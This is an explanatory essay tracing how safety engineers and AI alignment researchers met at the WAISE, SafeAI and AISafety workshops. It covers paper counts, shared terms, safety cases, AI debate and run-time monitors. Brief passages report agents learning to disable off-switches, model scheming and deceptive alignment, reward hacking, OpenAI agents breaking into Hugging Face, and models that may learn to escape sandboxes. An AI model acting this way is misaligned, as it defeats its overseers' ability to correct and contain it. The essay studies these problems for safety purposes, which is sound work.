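From 2020 the same eight people organised both workshops at AI conferences, SafeAI and AISafety: Huascar Espinoza, José Hernández-Orallo, Cynthia Chen, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Xiaowei Huang, Mauricio Castillo-Effen, Richard Mallah and John McDermid. Their call for SafeAI 2020, preserved by EasyChair, describes AISafety as a "sister" workshop. Of the 18 topics in that call, 17 also appear in their next one, AISafety (2020). Both calls include AGI, corrigibility and scalable oversight, so alignment researchers were still invited to these workshops after WAISE had dropped most of their topics.

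SafeAI 2020, in New York, was the last of the ten editions at which people met in person. In their opening slides, Espinoza and colleagues warned that, with so many perspectives present, participants could harshly criticise any paper for missing some important issue, and asked them to temper criticism with constructive discussion. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* (2020) lists 24 papers. The sessions covered attacks, assurance cases, the Landscape, fairness and uncertainty. Two of the three alignment papers were presented as posters, whereas five of the six in Honolulu had been talks.

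The team held the postponed AISafety 2020 online in January 2021. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* (2020) lists 16 papers. One, by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, is about systems that infer what a person wants from their choices but are wrong about which options they had. If a system detects someone taking the stairs but has no information that the lift is broken, it may infer that the person likes stairs.

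The next SafeAI followed within weeks, on 8 February 2021. It was held online from 8:00 to 16:30 UTC, which was midnight to 8:30 in the morning in California. Three engineers from Airbus and Thales gave the keynote, on a joint European and American effort to write standards for AI in aviation. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, report 44 submissions, compared with 33 for the first SafeAI. They accepted 13 full papers, a talk and 11 posters. Each full paper had ten minutes, and each poster had two.

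The team, now with Gabriel Pedroza as a ninth member, held AISafety 2021 online on 19 and 20 August. Espinoza, Pedroza and colleagues (2021) describe the workshop in *The IJCAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2021)*. The aviation engineers returned to present a paper on their standards in a session on qualification and certification.

### A safety argument with blanks to fill in

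In New York, the session on assurance cases included "Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems", by Chiara Picardi, Ibrahim Habli and three colleagues. An argument pattern is a reusable outline of a safety case. It contains the claims, with blanks for the details that engineers fill in for their own product. Four of the five researchers had presented a pattern for medical diagnosis systems at SAFECOMP five months earlier.

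A simplified pattern for the pedestrian detector in an automatic emergency brake shows why patterns need a process to go with them. The top claim is that [component] meets its safety requirements in [operational design domain]. Four claims support it:

1. The requirements follow from the hazards of [vehicle].
2. The training data are adequate for the requirements.
3. The trained model meets the requirements on data it has not seen before.
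4. [Monitor] will detect a drop in performance once the vehicle is in use.

Engineers need evidence for each claim, and they have to produce it at a different stage of development. For the first claim they need a hazard analysis. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It then needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 7) ≈ 21 metres

to stop, so the detector must recognise a pedestrian at least 21 metres away.

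The second and third claims need data collected with this requirement in mind. To be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, the engineers need about 3,000 independent test cases without a miss. But if only 20 of those cases show wheelchair users, the engineers can be equally confident only that it misses fewer than about 14% of wheelchair users. They can't sensibly exclude wheelchair users from the roads, so they have to collect more images of them before they can make the claim.

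A pattern makes such gaps easier to see, because an engineer who has no evidence for a claim leaves a box empty. But an engineer can fill every box with weak evidence, so a completed pattern does not guarantee that the claims are true. The pattern goes further than Bragg and Habli's sketch from Västerås, which left out the evidence. Other engineers were working on the same idea. WAISE 2020 had two papers on safety or assurance case patterns for machine learning, and another SAFECOMP workshop on the same day had a third.

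### When the honest side wins a debate

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey presented the poster "(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?" at the same workshop. Carey had also written the Safe ML paper on quantilization. In an AI debate, two systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. AI safety researchers proposed it as a form of scalable oversight, since a person may be able to judge an argument about a question they could not answer alone. The method is useful only if the honest side tends to win.

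An invented example shows why that depends on the question. A car passed 60 of its 100 test drives and failed 40, and an inspector asks whether it passed most of them. Two systems know all the results, and one argues for yes and the other for no. In each round, each system shows the inspector one genuine record that supports its side, and the inspector sides with whichever has shown more. The score stays level through round 40. The honest system wins in round 41, when its opponent has no failures left to show. In general, if b records support the wrong answer, the honest system needs b + 1 rounds to win. An inspector who ignored both systems and drew 21 records at random would get the right answer more than four times in five.

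Suppose the inspector asks whether the car passed every test. The honest system shows one failure and wins in the first round. If the car had passed them all, a system arguing otherwise would have no failure to show. Debate therefore favours the truth when a single fact can settle the question, but may fail when the answer depends on weighing many facts and the debaters can choose which to show. A better judge would also help, because an inspector who knew that both sides were choosing their records would not read much into a tied score and could ask for a random sample.

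Safety engineers have a similar problem, because a manufacturer seeking approval chooses the evidence for its own safety case. An opponent could help the assessor check a claim such as "every hazard has a requirement", which one counterexample refutes. For claims about average performance, a pattern may work better, because it specifies in advance which evidence the manufacturer has to show. The two papers would have gone well together on one of the workshop's panels, but the organisers put one in the session on assurance cases and the other among the posters.

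### Sorting 175 papers

The next table covers all ten editions from 2018 to 2021. Besides the lists already named, it uses dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2021* (2021) and dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* (2021). Each paper is counted once, by its title or, if the title is unclear, by its session:

- Engineering assurance covers ways to find, measure or limit errors in a learned component or a machine. It includes uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs, testing, monitoring, standards and safety cases.
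- Alignment or AGI covers the goals, values, side effects and control of AI systems, and systems with very general abilities.
- Attacks and security covers people who attack, deceive or spy.
- Ethics and policy covers fairness, responsibility, law and explanation.
- Other covers new methods of planning and learning, and papers about the field itself.

| Edition | Papers | Engineering assurance | Alignment or AGI | Attacks and security | Ethics and policy | Other |
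|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE 2018 | 17 | 10 (59%) | 2 (12%) | 1 (6%) | 3 (18%) | 1 (6%) |
| WAISE 2019 | 13 | 11 (85%) | 0 | 1 (8%) | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| WAISE 2020 | 11 | 10 (91%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (9%) |
| WAISE 2021 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 1 (10%) | 0 | 2 (20%) | 1 (10%) |
| SafeAI 2019 | 22 | 4 (18%) | 6 (27%) | 6 (27%) | 2 (9%) | 4 (18%) |
| SafeAI 2020 | 24 | 9 (38%) | 3 (13%) | 3 (13%) | 5 (21%) | 4 (17%) |
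| SafeAI 2021 | 23 | 14 (61%) | 3 (13%) | 3 (13%) | 2 (9%) | 1 (4%) |
| AISafety 2019 | 21 | 5 (24%) | 8 (38%) | 2 (10%) | 4 (19%) | 2 (10%) |
| AISafety 2020 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 3 (19%) | 3 (19%) | 1 (6%) | 3 (19%) |
| AISafety 2021 | 18 | 9 (50%) | 4 (22%) | 3 (17%) | 2 (11%) | 0 |

Some papers could be classified differently. Papers on distributional shift count as engineering because most are about detecting unfamiliar inputs to a classifier, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* includes distributional shift among its problems. Freedman's paper on matching kidney donors with patients counts as alignment because its title is about "aligning" with people's preferences, though it could equally count as ethics. A paper on how to extract money from people who follow causal decision theory, a theory of rational choice, also counts as alignment because no other category fits better. Papers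 on detecting fake news and faked videos count as security.

Alignment researchers did go to the AI conferences, which received 27 of the 30 alignment papers. The number of these papers at SafeAI and AISafety combined fell from 14 of 43 in 2019 to 6 of 40 in 2020 and 7 of 41 in 2021. Counting six borderline titles, on subjects such as law-abiding agents and ethical planning, would raise the later figures to 8 and 11, still below 14. The pandemic can't explain the drop at SafeAI, because papers for the 2020 workshop in New York were due in November 2019.

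The later alignment papers also came from fewer people. Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote all four at AISafety 2021. SafeAI had three in 2020 and three in 2021, and the organisers wrote one each year. Nobody who wrote either of the two papers on side effects at AISafety 2019 published in a later edition of any series, but the problem remained popular. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced SafeLife, a test environment for side effects, at SafeAI 2020. A year later, three of the papers and talks at SafeAI were about side effects, and one reported experiments in SafeLife.

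Engineering filled the gap, rising from 21% of papers at the two AI-conference workshops in the 2019 editions to 38% in 2020 and 56% in 2021. Much of this growth came from machine-learning research on uncertainty and on testing neural networks, so the figures overstate how far safety engineering itself had spread. A stricter measure is the number of titles that mention hazards, safety cases, assurance, certification or standards, which was four in the 2019 editions, two in 2020 and four in 2021. WAISE 2020 alone had three such titles among its 11 papers.

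### Who crossed over

At least 44 of nearly 500 authors wrote for more than one series. The table lists them, along with the people who organised more than one. For WAISE, it includes the organisers of the first three editions.

| Series | Organisers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Castillo-Effen, Espinoza | Banerjee, Behzadan, Gupta, Habli, Knoll, Lamrani, Osman, Shafaei, Yampolskiy |
| WAISE and SafeAI | None | Ashmore, Cârlan, Czarnecki, Fratrik, Hawkins, Hay, Koopman, Kugele, Munir, Putzer, Rahwan, Safron, Salay, Sarma, Wozniak |
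| WAISE and AISafety | None | Arnez, Dignum, Espinoza, Gauerhof, Hsu, Jia, Jöckel, Kläs, Radermacher, Terrier |
| SafeAI and AISafety | Chen, Hernández-Orallo, Huang, Mallah, McDermid, Ó hÉigeartaigh | Banks, Henne, Lindner, Precup, Roscher, Schmoeller Roza, Schwaiger, Weiss, Wotawa, Zilberstein |

Eight of the 18 organisers (44%) worked on more than one series, compared with about 9% of authors. The difference is mainly due to one team running both workshops at AI conferences. Only two organisers, Espinoza and Castillo-Effen, worked on both WAISE and an AI-conference workshop. They make up 11% of organisers, not much more than the 7% of authors who published at both kinds of workshop.

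Thirty-four people wrote for both WAISE and the workshops at AI conferences, and most of them were engineers. Twenty-five wrote papers on engineering assurance. Six wrote on alignment, and all six contributed to the two alignment papers at the first WAISE. After 2018, the only alignment paper at WAISE was the one on reward gaming, and neither of its authors wrote for the AI conference workshops. Engineers therefore brought their work to the AI conferences much more often than alignment researchers brought theirs to SAFECOMP.

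None of the 44 people who took part at more than one conference wrote both an engineering assurance paper and an alignment paper for the workshops. Habli and Vahid Behzadan each wrote or co-wrote at least seven papers across the three series, but none together. Habli's were mostly about safety arguments, and Behzadan's were mostly about attacks and misbehaving agents.

The reviewers overlapped more than the authors. WAISE (2020) lists a programme committee of 34, 15 of whom also reviewed for SafeAI 2021. SafeAI's reviewers that year included Russell, Nitzberg, Yampolskiy and Victoria Krakovna as well as Koopman, Ashmore and Salay. At least two committee members read each submission, but the organisers did not publish who read which, so it is unclear whether an engineer reviewed an alignment paper.

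The discussants, whose job was to criticise each session's papers, are better documented. The organisers of SafeAI 2021 filled six of its eight places for discussants. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mallah, both from organisations concerned with long-term risk, discussed the session that contained two of the alignment papers. Espinoza and Huang, who had both co-written papers on the reliability or uncertainty of neural networks, discussed the session on assurance. The discussants included people from both traditions, so the organisers could have swapped the two pairs.

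It is less clear which of the series still run in 2026. Mallah's biography implies that SafeAI and AISafety do, but such pages often go out of date. He was not an organiser of WAISE in its first three years, so his biography doesn't show whether that series continues.

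## Which terms the two groups came to share

Few people wrote for both sides of the workshops, but either group could also pick up the other's terms by reading its papers. The table shows what six terms usually meant to each group between 2018 and 2021. "Borrowed" means one group used the other's existing term with a different meaning.

| Term | Safety engineers | AI safety researchers | Verdict, 2018–2021 |
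|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | An acceptably low risk of harm in a given use | No harm from a system that does something its designers did not intend | Shared |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The same in principle, but often a scenario without an estimate | Shared |
| Assurance | Justified confidence that a system has a required property | Monitoring, understanding and controlling a system | Borrowed with a changed meaning |
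| Specification | A written requirement to check the system against | The objective, and also the designers' wishes and the system's behaviour | Borrowed with a changed meaning |
| Side effect | Not a standard term | A change to the environment that the task did not require | AI safety researchers only |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe | Hardly used | Safety engineers only |

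### Safety and risk

Both groups used "safety" to mean avoiding harm, but they had different harms in mind. At SafeAI, Koopman and Fratrik warned that a car could pass every item on their list and still not be safe, meaning that it could still hurt someone. At WAISE, Behzadan and his co-authors also counted harm to the AI agent itself.

Engineers and AI safety researchers still disagree about which harms to consider. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a University of York paper on safety cases for the most capable AI systems, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that engineers consider physical harm, environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. They contrast this with a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, which covers only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The York researchers ask whether a wrongly specified goal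 becomes a hazardous event only when it could do that much harm. An engineer would record it as a hazard if it could injure even one person.

The engineers' definition of risk works well for ordinary accidents. At WAISE, Feth, Akram and colleagues applied it to driving situations. Alignment researchers sometimes worked with the same quantity. For example, Ryan Carey's bound at the Safe ML workshop limited an agent's expected harm.

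The definition is harder to use for human extinction. The simplest way to combine a probability p with a severity S is to multiply them, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite. Then p × S is infinite for every p above zero, and a one-in-a-billion chance scores the same as an even chance. The formula therefore can't be used to tell whether a safeguard has helped.

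One suggestion is a principle from British safety regulation, that developers should make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Developers may stop reducing risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if even a tiny reduction in the probability of a catastrophe has infinite value, no effort is disproportionate. Somebody must first put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a limit on its probability alone.

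### Two meanings of "assurance"

For engineers, assurance is confidence backed by reasons. They produce it by collecting evidence and building an argument, often for an outside assessor. Picardi, Habli and three colleagues used the word in this sense in the title of their SafeAI 2020 paper on "assurance argument patterns". In DeepMind's 2018 scheme, assurance is something people do to a system, such as monitoring it, working out why it acts as it does, or interrupting it.

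The hospital robot that carries linen might have a remote stop button and a program that alerts staff when it takes an unusual route. The hospital would then have some assurance in DeepMind's sense, because people can watch the robot and stop it. An engineer would ask how many dangerous routes the program misses, how quickly staff respond, and whether the button works when the wireless network fails. Without answers, the engineer would say that the robot has two safety features and that nobody has assurance about either. A linen trolley on fixed rails might have years of test records and no monitoring. An engineer could be confident in it, though it would have little assurance in DeepMind's sense.

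Engineers have a term that comes close to DeepMind's meaning. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025), by Winther and Fredriksen of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, describes "run-time assurance", which engineers use for a component they cannot verify in advance. In the paper's example, engineers add an AI controller and a monitor to an industrial plant whose existing control program they have approved. In each cycle of reading the sensors and sending commands, the monitor selects whether the AI or the old program controls the next cycle. It checks the state of the plant, not the AI's output, so the AI can keep control, whatever commands it sends, until the last moment at which the old program could still prevent an accident.

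An invented case shows why the speed of the process matters. A vessel must stay below 200°C, and the old program needs five minutes to stop a rise in temperature. If the AI can heat the vessel by at most 2°C a minute, the monitor must hand over control by

200 − 2 × 5 = 190°C.

If the AI could heat it by 40°C a minute, the monitor would have to hand over at 200 − 40 × 5 = 0°C, so the AI could hardly ever run.

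In a plant with no separate safety system, Winther and Fredriksen want the engineers to support three claims:

- The monitor detects that the plant is leaving its defined limits, and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old program can keep the plant safe once it has control.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old program to fail in this.

DeepMind's researchers would use "assurance" for the monitor and the handover, while engineers would reserve the word for justified confidence in the three claims. A project can need both, so anyone who reports that "assurance is in place" should say whether they have built a monitor or shown that it works.

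Alignment research would also have been useful to the engineers for the third claim. Winther and Fredriksen regard it as a familiar type of claim, though not a trivial one, which seems right for a temperature controller with no access to the monitor's code. But Turner and his co-authors had shown at AISafety 2019 that some agents in their gridworlds learned to disable an off-switch, and the same claim would be false for those agents.

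AI safety researchers have partly moved to plainer words. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 papers, bases its categories on DeepMind's but has no heading called "assurance". Instead, it lists 72 papers on "lack of monitoring" and 57 on "lack of control enforcement". Feakins and colleagues use "assurance" to name the engineers' community, which they contrast with the "alignment" community. Two papers are too few to show how the whole field uses the term, but both choices favour the engineers' meaning.

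### Specification and side effects

Engineers write a specification so that they can check the system against it. DeepMind's "revealed specification" is what the system does, which engineers would call its behaviour. They would learn little by checking that behaviour against itself. In their survey at SafeAI 2019, Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors had also found DeepMind's terms too coarse. At the same workshop, Banks and Ashmore stretched the engineering sense of "specification" by treating training data as a kind of requirement.

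The idea behind DeepMind's terms was already familiar to engineers. In *A System Safety Perspective for Developing and Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at SafeAI on 1 March 2022, Dobbe (2022) quoted Nancy Leveson's observation that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years stemmed from flawed requirements, not coding errors. DeepMind's researchers would describe such a flaw as a gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. Engineers look for this gap when they validate a system.

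AI researchers do not agree on which problems count as specification problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count 66 papers on "system misspecification", a category that includes misunderstood requirements but also badly chosen training settings, slow retraining and some privacy violations. They put goals that conflict with human preferences under "lack of control enforcement". The organisers of Safe ML had done nearly the opposite, putting human preferences under specification and privacy under assurance, although both groups started from DeepMind's scheme.

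"Side effect" remained a term of AI safety researchers. Krakovna and Turner gave it a mathematical form at AISafety 2019. The WAISE organisers listed negative side effects in their first two calls, but no WAISE paper addressed them. Engineers already had "harm" and "hazard" for cases like the broken vase, so they had little need for another word.

Engineers who write about alignment still do without the term "side effect". Feakins and colleagues at York mention that training a model on people's ratings can make it more sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or tells them what they want to hear. Most people would call this a side effect of the training, but Feakins and colleagues describe it as a risk that a developer may choose to "own", which is how engineers speak of a danger that someone has knowingly accepted.

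### Where AI developers found the safety case

At the workshops up to 2021, only engineers made much use of the safety case, from Bragg and Habli's sketch at the first WAISE to the argument patterns of 2020. Feakins and colleagues trace the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They also cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, the graphical language that Bragg and Habli used. Other industries adopted safety cases too, and recent uses include healthcare and high-rise buildings.

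Two papers from 2024 brought the safety case into the discussion of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer and his co-authors introduced it as a method used in six British industries, citing a 2016 work by Mark Sujan and colleagues. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, took its definition from a 2007 Ministry of Defence standard. For the method's use in other industries, it cited Sujan and two other works, one of them from the Health Foundation, a British charity. When introducing the safety case, both papers drew directly on older safety engineering and cited no papers from WAISE, SafeAI or AISafety.

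Others then built on these two papers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Its researchers used the types of argument that Clymer and his co-authors had proposed. One of the institute's templates is for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The Singapore Consensus and the 2025 International AI Safety Report used both 2024 papers to define "safety case".

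### How the meaning changed

Buhl and colleagues kept the core of the engineers' meaning by treating "safe enough" as equivalent to posing no "unacceptable risk". Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when and how AI researchers build safety cases.

Engineers begin a safety case when they start developing a system and revise it until the system goes out of use. The York paper finds that AI researchers mostly write one for a finished model, to show that it has no dangerous capabilities or that its safeguards work. It compares this with aviation, where an engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. Engineers also test what happens when a bird hits the engine, but they would not base the whole safety argument on test flights that ended without a crash.

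The York authors also found more specific departures from engineering practice:

- In the template about cyberattacks, a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. If a model fails 50 hacking tasks, for example, someone still has to explain why it would also fail at tasks that nobody tried.
- Clymer and his co-authors suggested turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards. Engineers value safety cases partly because each argument can fit its own system.
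- The same paper proposed that assessors review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, and the International AI Safety Report took this up. The Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant as a replacement for safety cases.

The York authors' complaint about timing is fairer to Clymer and his co-authors, who say they focus on deployment decisions, than to Buhl and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues ask developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and their definition of development includes design, training and safeguards. The York authors acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system.

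Feakins and colleagues also give their own example, in which the top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it they place two hazardous events: a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal. For each event they ask for evidence from development, deployment and after deployment.

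For weapons, the York authors start from the fact that developers cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from a model's vast training text. Developers can then train the model on human ratings to refuse dangerous requests. Since this works imperfectly, they can add "deliberative alignment", further training to reduce the number of harmful answers. Finally, they record the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. The example shows how the parts fit together, but the York authors do not apply it to a particular model or estimate the remaining risk.

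Such an estimate would be hard to make. The York paper cites a report by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, that deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. In the engineers' formula, this rate is only part of the probability of harm. A developer would also need to know how often scheming leads to damage, and how bad that damage is. If a model schemed as often in use as in these tests, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases of scheming in every million tasks it carried out.

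Some AI researchers distrust safety cases, a method their field adopted from engineers. Ryan Greenblatt argued on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk, because safety cases have bad effects on how people reason. Engineers have long had a similar objection, and use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms what its authors had already decided.

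### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for safety cases that would cover the training of its models. The document begins by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI attributes safety cases to "other safety-critical industries" and mentions aviation and nuclear power, but names no author or workshop in this opening.

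OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Feakins and colleagues had criticised AI researchers for concentrating on deployment, but OpenAI had now started with training.

Bragg and Habli's paper from the first WAISE was also about reinforcement learning. The table lists the claims in their argument next to the guidelines that The Indian Express describes.

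| Claim in the WAISE paper (2018) | Related guideline from OpenAI (2026) |
|---|---|
| The system is in a safe configuration | Strengthen the sandboxes that isolate models, and have models attack them to find weaknesses |
| Learning introduces no new hazardous behaviour | Avoid rewarding reward hacks, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment |
| The system can move safely to a fail-safe state, and is in that state | Watch agents live, alert a person on call, and automatically pause the run |

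Pausing a training run is easier than handing control of a fast car back to its driver, as long as the agents are still inside the sandbox. The guidelines also cover reward hacking, which Bragg and Habli had left off their list of difficulties. OpenAI's first defence against it is to avoid rewarding such behaviour. A plan for real training runs thus included both an alignment problem and an engineering method. OpenAI could have reached similar measures by starting from the same textbooks, without anyone there having read the WAISE paper.

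To turn a list of measures into a safety case, OpenAI would also need evidence that each measure works and an argument that together they are enough. For example, the guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that someone is testing them. If a model does, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

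By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI now divided a model's life into research, internal use and external use, and required a safety review before each move to the next stage. This is closer to what the York authors had asked for than rules covering only training would be.

### Links through people

Several people from the workshops took part in the later discussion of safety cases, though it did not draw on their workshop papers. John McDermid, who had presented the York framework at AISafety 2019, and Stuart Russell, who had served on the first WAISE steering committee, both helped write the International AI Safety Report. Russell, Mark Nitzberg, Richard Mallah and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh all helped write the Singapore Consensus.

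These names are weak evidence of influence, because both documents have dozens of authors and the author lists do not show who shaped which passage. McDermid had spent years working on the engineers' kind of safety case, yet the report he co-wrote used the 2024 definitions and repeated the recommendation about risk cases.

Papers with fewer authors provide better evidence. David Krueger, who spoke at Safe ML in 2019, co-wrote Clymer's four-author paper. Sujan, whose work both 2024 papers cite, later wrote about AI safety cases with McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, who together wrote the York framework. Habli also wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* with Feakins and a third author. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* has 85 references and cites no papers from the three workshop series, but it does cite later research by people who had presented alignment papers at the workshops, including Victoria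 Krakovna, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Rachel Freedman.

The York authors also list a 2025 AI safety case by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It is based on debate between AI systems, which was the subject of Kovařík and Carey's poster at SafeAI 2020.

### The case for a common field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make the broadest case that AI safety research belongs with older work on the safety of technology. They searched two large databases of academic papers on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 candidates. They added 117 by following citations from influential papers, then read and filtered the results, which left 383. They sorted these by the danger each addressed and mapped which words appeared together in titles and abstracts.

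Their map has four clusters. One covers people and society, with words such as "trust" and "accountability", another covers the control of learning agents, and the other two cover classifiers and attacks. They counted 110 papers on noisy or unusual data but only 20 on "undesirable behaviour", the category that includes arguments about superintelligence. They conclude that AI safety research extends traditional safety practice and should not be defined by the threat of human extinction.

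The cluster on controlling agents supports this view best, because its researchers use the same mathematics as control engineers. Some of the papers use Lyapunov functions, which Peter Ladkin had wanted used for flight control. Winther and Fredriksen would support two of their three claims about the plant with control barrier functions, a related tool for keeping a system within safe limits.

Other parts of the review are weaker evidence about engineers and AI safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use "shared vocabulary" to mean terms such as "corrigibility" that researchers apply to both near-term and long-term problems. Both kinds of problem can belong to AI research, so these terms can be shared without any engineer using them. They compare the cluster on classifiers to reliability engineering, but Ladkin had complained in the dispute of November 2018 that AI researchers confused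 reliability with safety. Only seven of the 383 papers reported tests in the real world. The reviewers also excluded papers that applied only to one narrow domain, which probably removed some of safety engineers' work on particular machines.

### The case for separate fields

In his talk at SafeAI in 2022, Dobbe put "AI safety" in quotation marks and listed it, with work on bias, as a technical "reflex" to the harms of AI. He warned that technical fixes could widen the gap between what society wants and what technology can do. As an alternative he offered seven lessons from Leveson:

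1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
2. Accidents involve people and organisations as well as machines, and a simple chain of events cannot describe them adequately.
3. There may be better ways to understand risk than probabilities.
4. Operators make errors because of the environment in which they work.
5. Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe.
6. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, but people can prevent this or detect it from early signs.
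7. Blame makes it harder to learn from an accident.

AI safety researchers had reached lessons 1 and 5 on their own through their work on reward hacking. The two fields differed more on lessons 2, 4 and 7, because these concern operators, managers and organisations, which the alignment papers at the workshops mostly left out.

But engineers also disagree with each other about lesson 3. Ladkin had relied on a numerical limit for the risk of flight controls, while Dobbe describes probabilistic methods as unable to guarantee safety. He proposes that developers model how a system, its controllers and the people around it interact, and then set constraints on them. So Dobbe differs from many safety engineers in some of the same ways he differs from AI safety researchers.

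The gap between the two groups remained in 2025. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, relies mainly on Leveson to criticise what it presents as the dominant understanding of AI safety, though it welcomes the report's mention of system safety methods.

Winther and Fredriksen wrote about AI and safety in 2025 without citing any alignment research. They use "safe AI" to mean a component that engineers can assure, and they think that aiming for it often wastes effort. They would rather build a system that stays safe whatever the AI does. For example, a car could use AI for smooth cruise control and leave collision avoidance to radar and simple rules. If the AI made a mistake, the simple system might brake unnecessarily, which they class as a reliability problem. They limit this advice to physical systems, leave out how people interact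 with AI, and accept that AI may be the only realistic option for some tasks, such as autonomous driving.

OpenAI has since adopted a similar strategy. It relies heavily on sandboxes and other security measures during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It combines several layers of protection and calls this "defense in depth", a phrase that Winther and Fredriksen also use. They argued that it hardly matters whether the AI keeps learning, as long as the layer around it is sound. This is reasonable for a controller that only sets temperatures, but a model that learns more may also learn how to get through that layer, so OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from their sandboxes.
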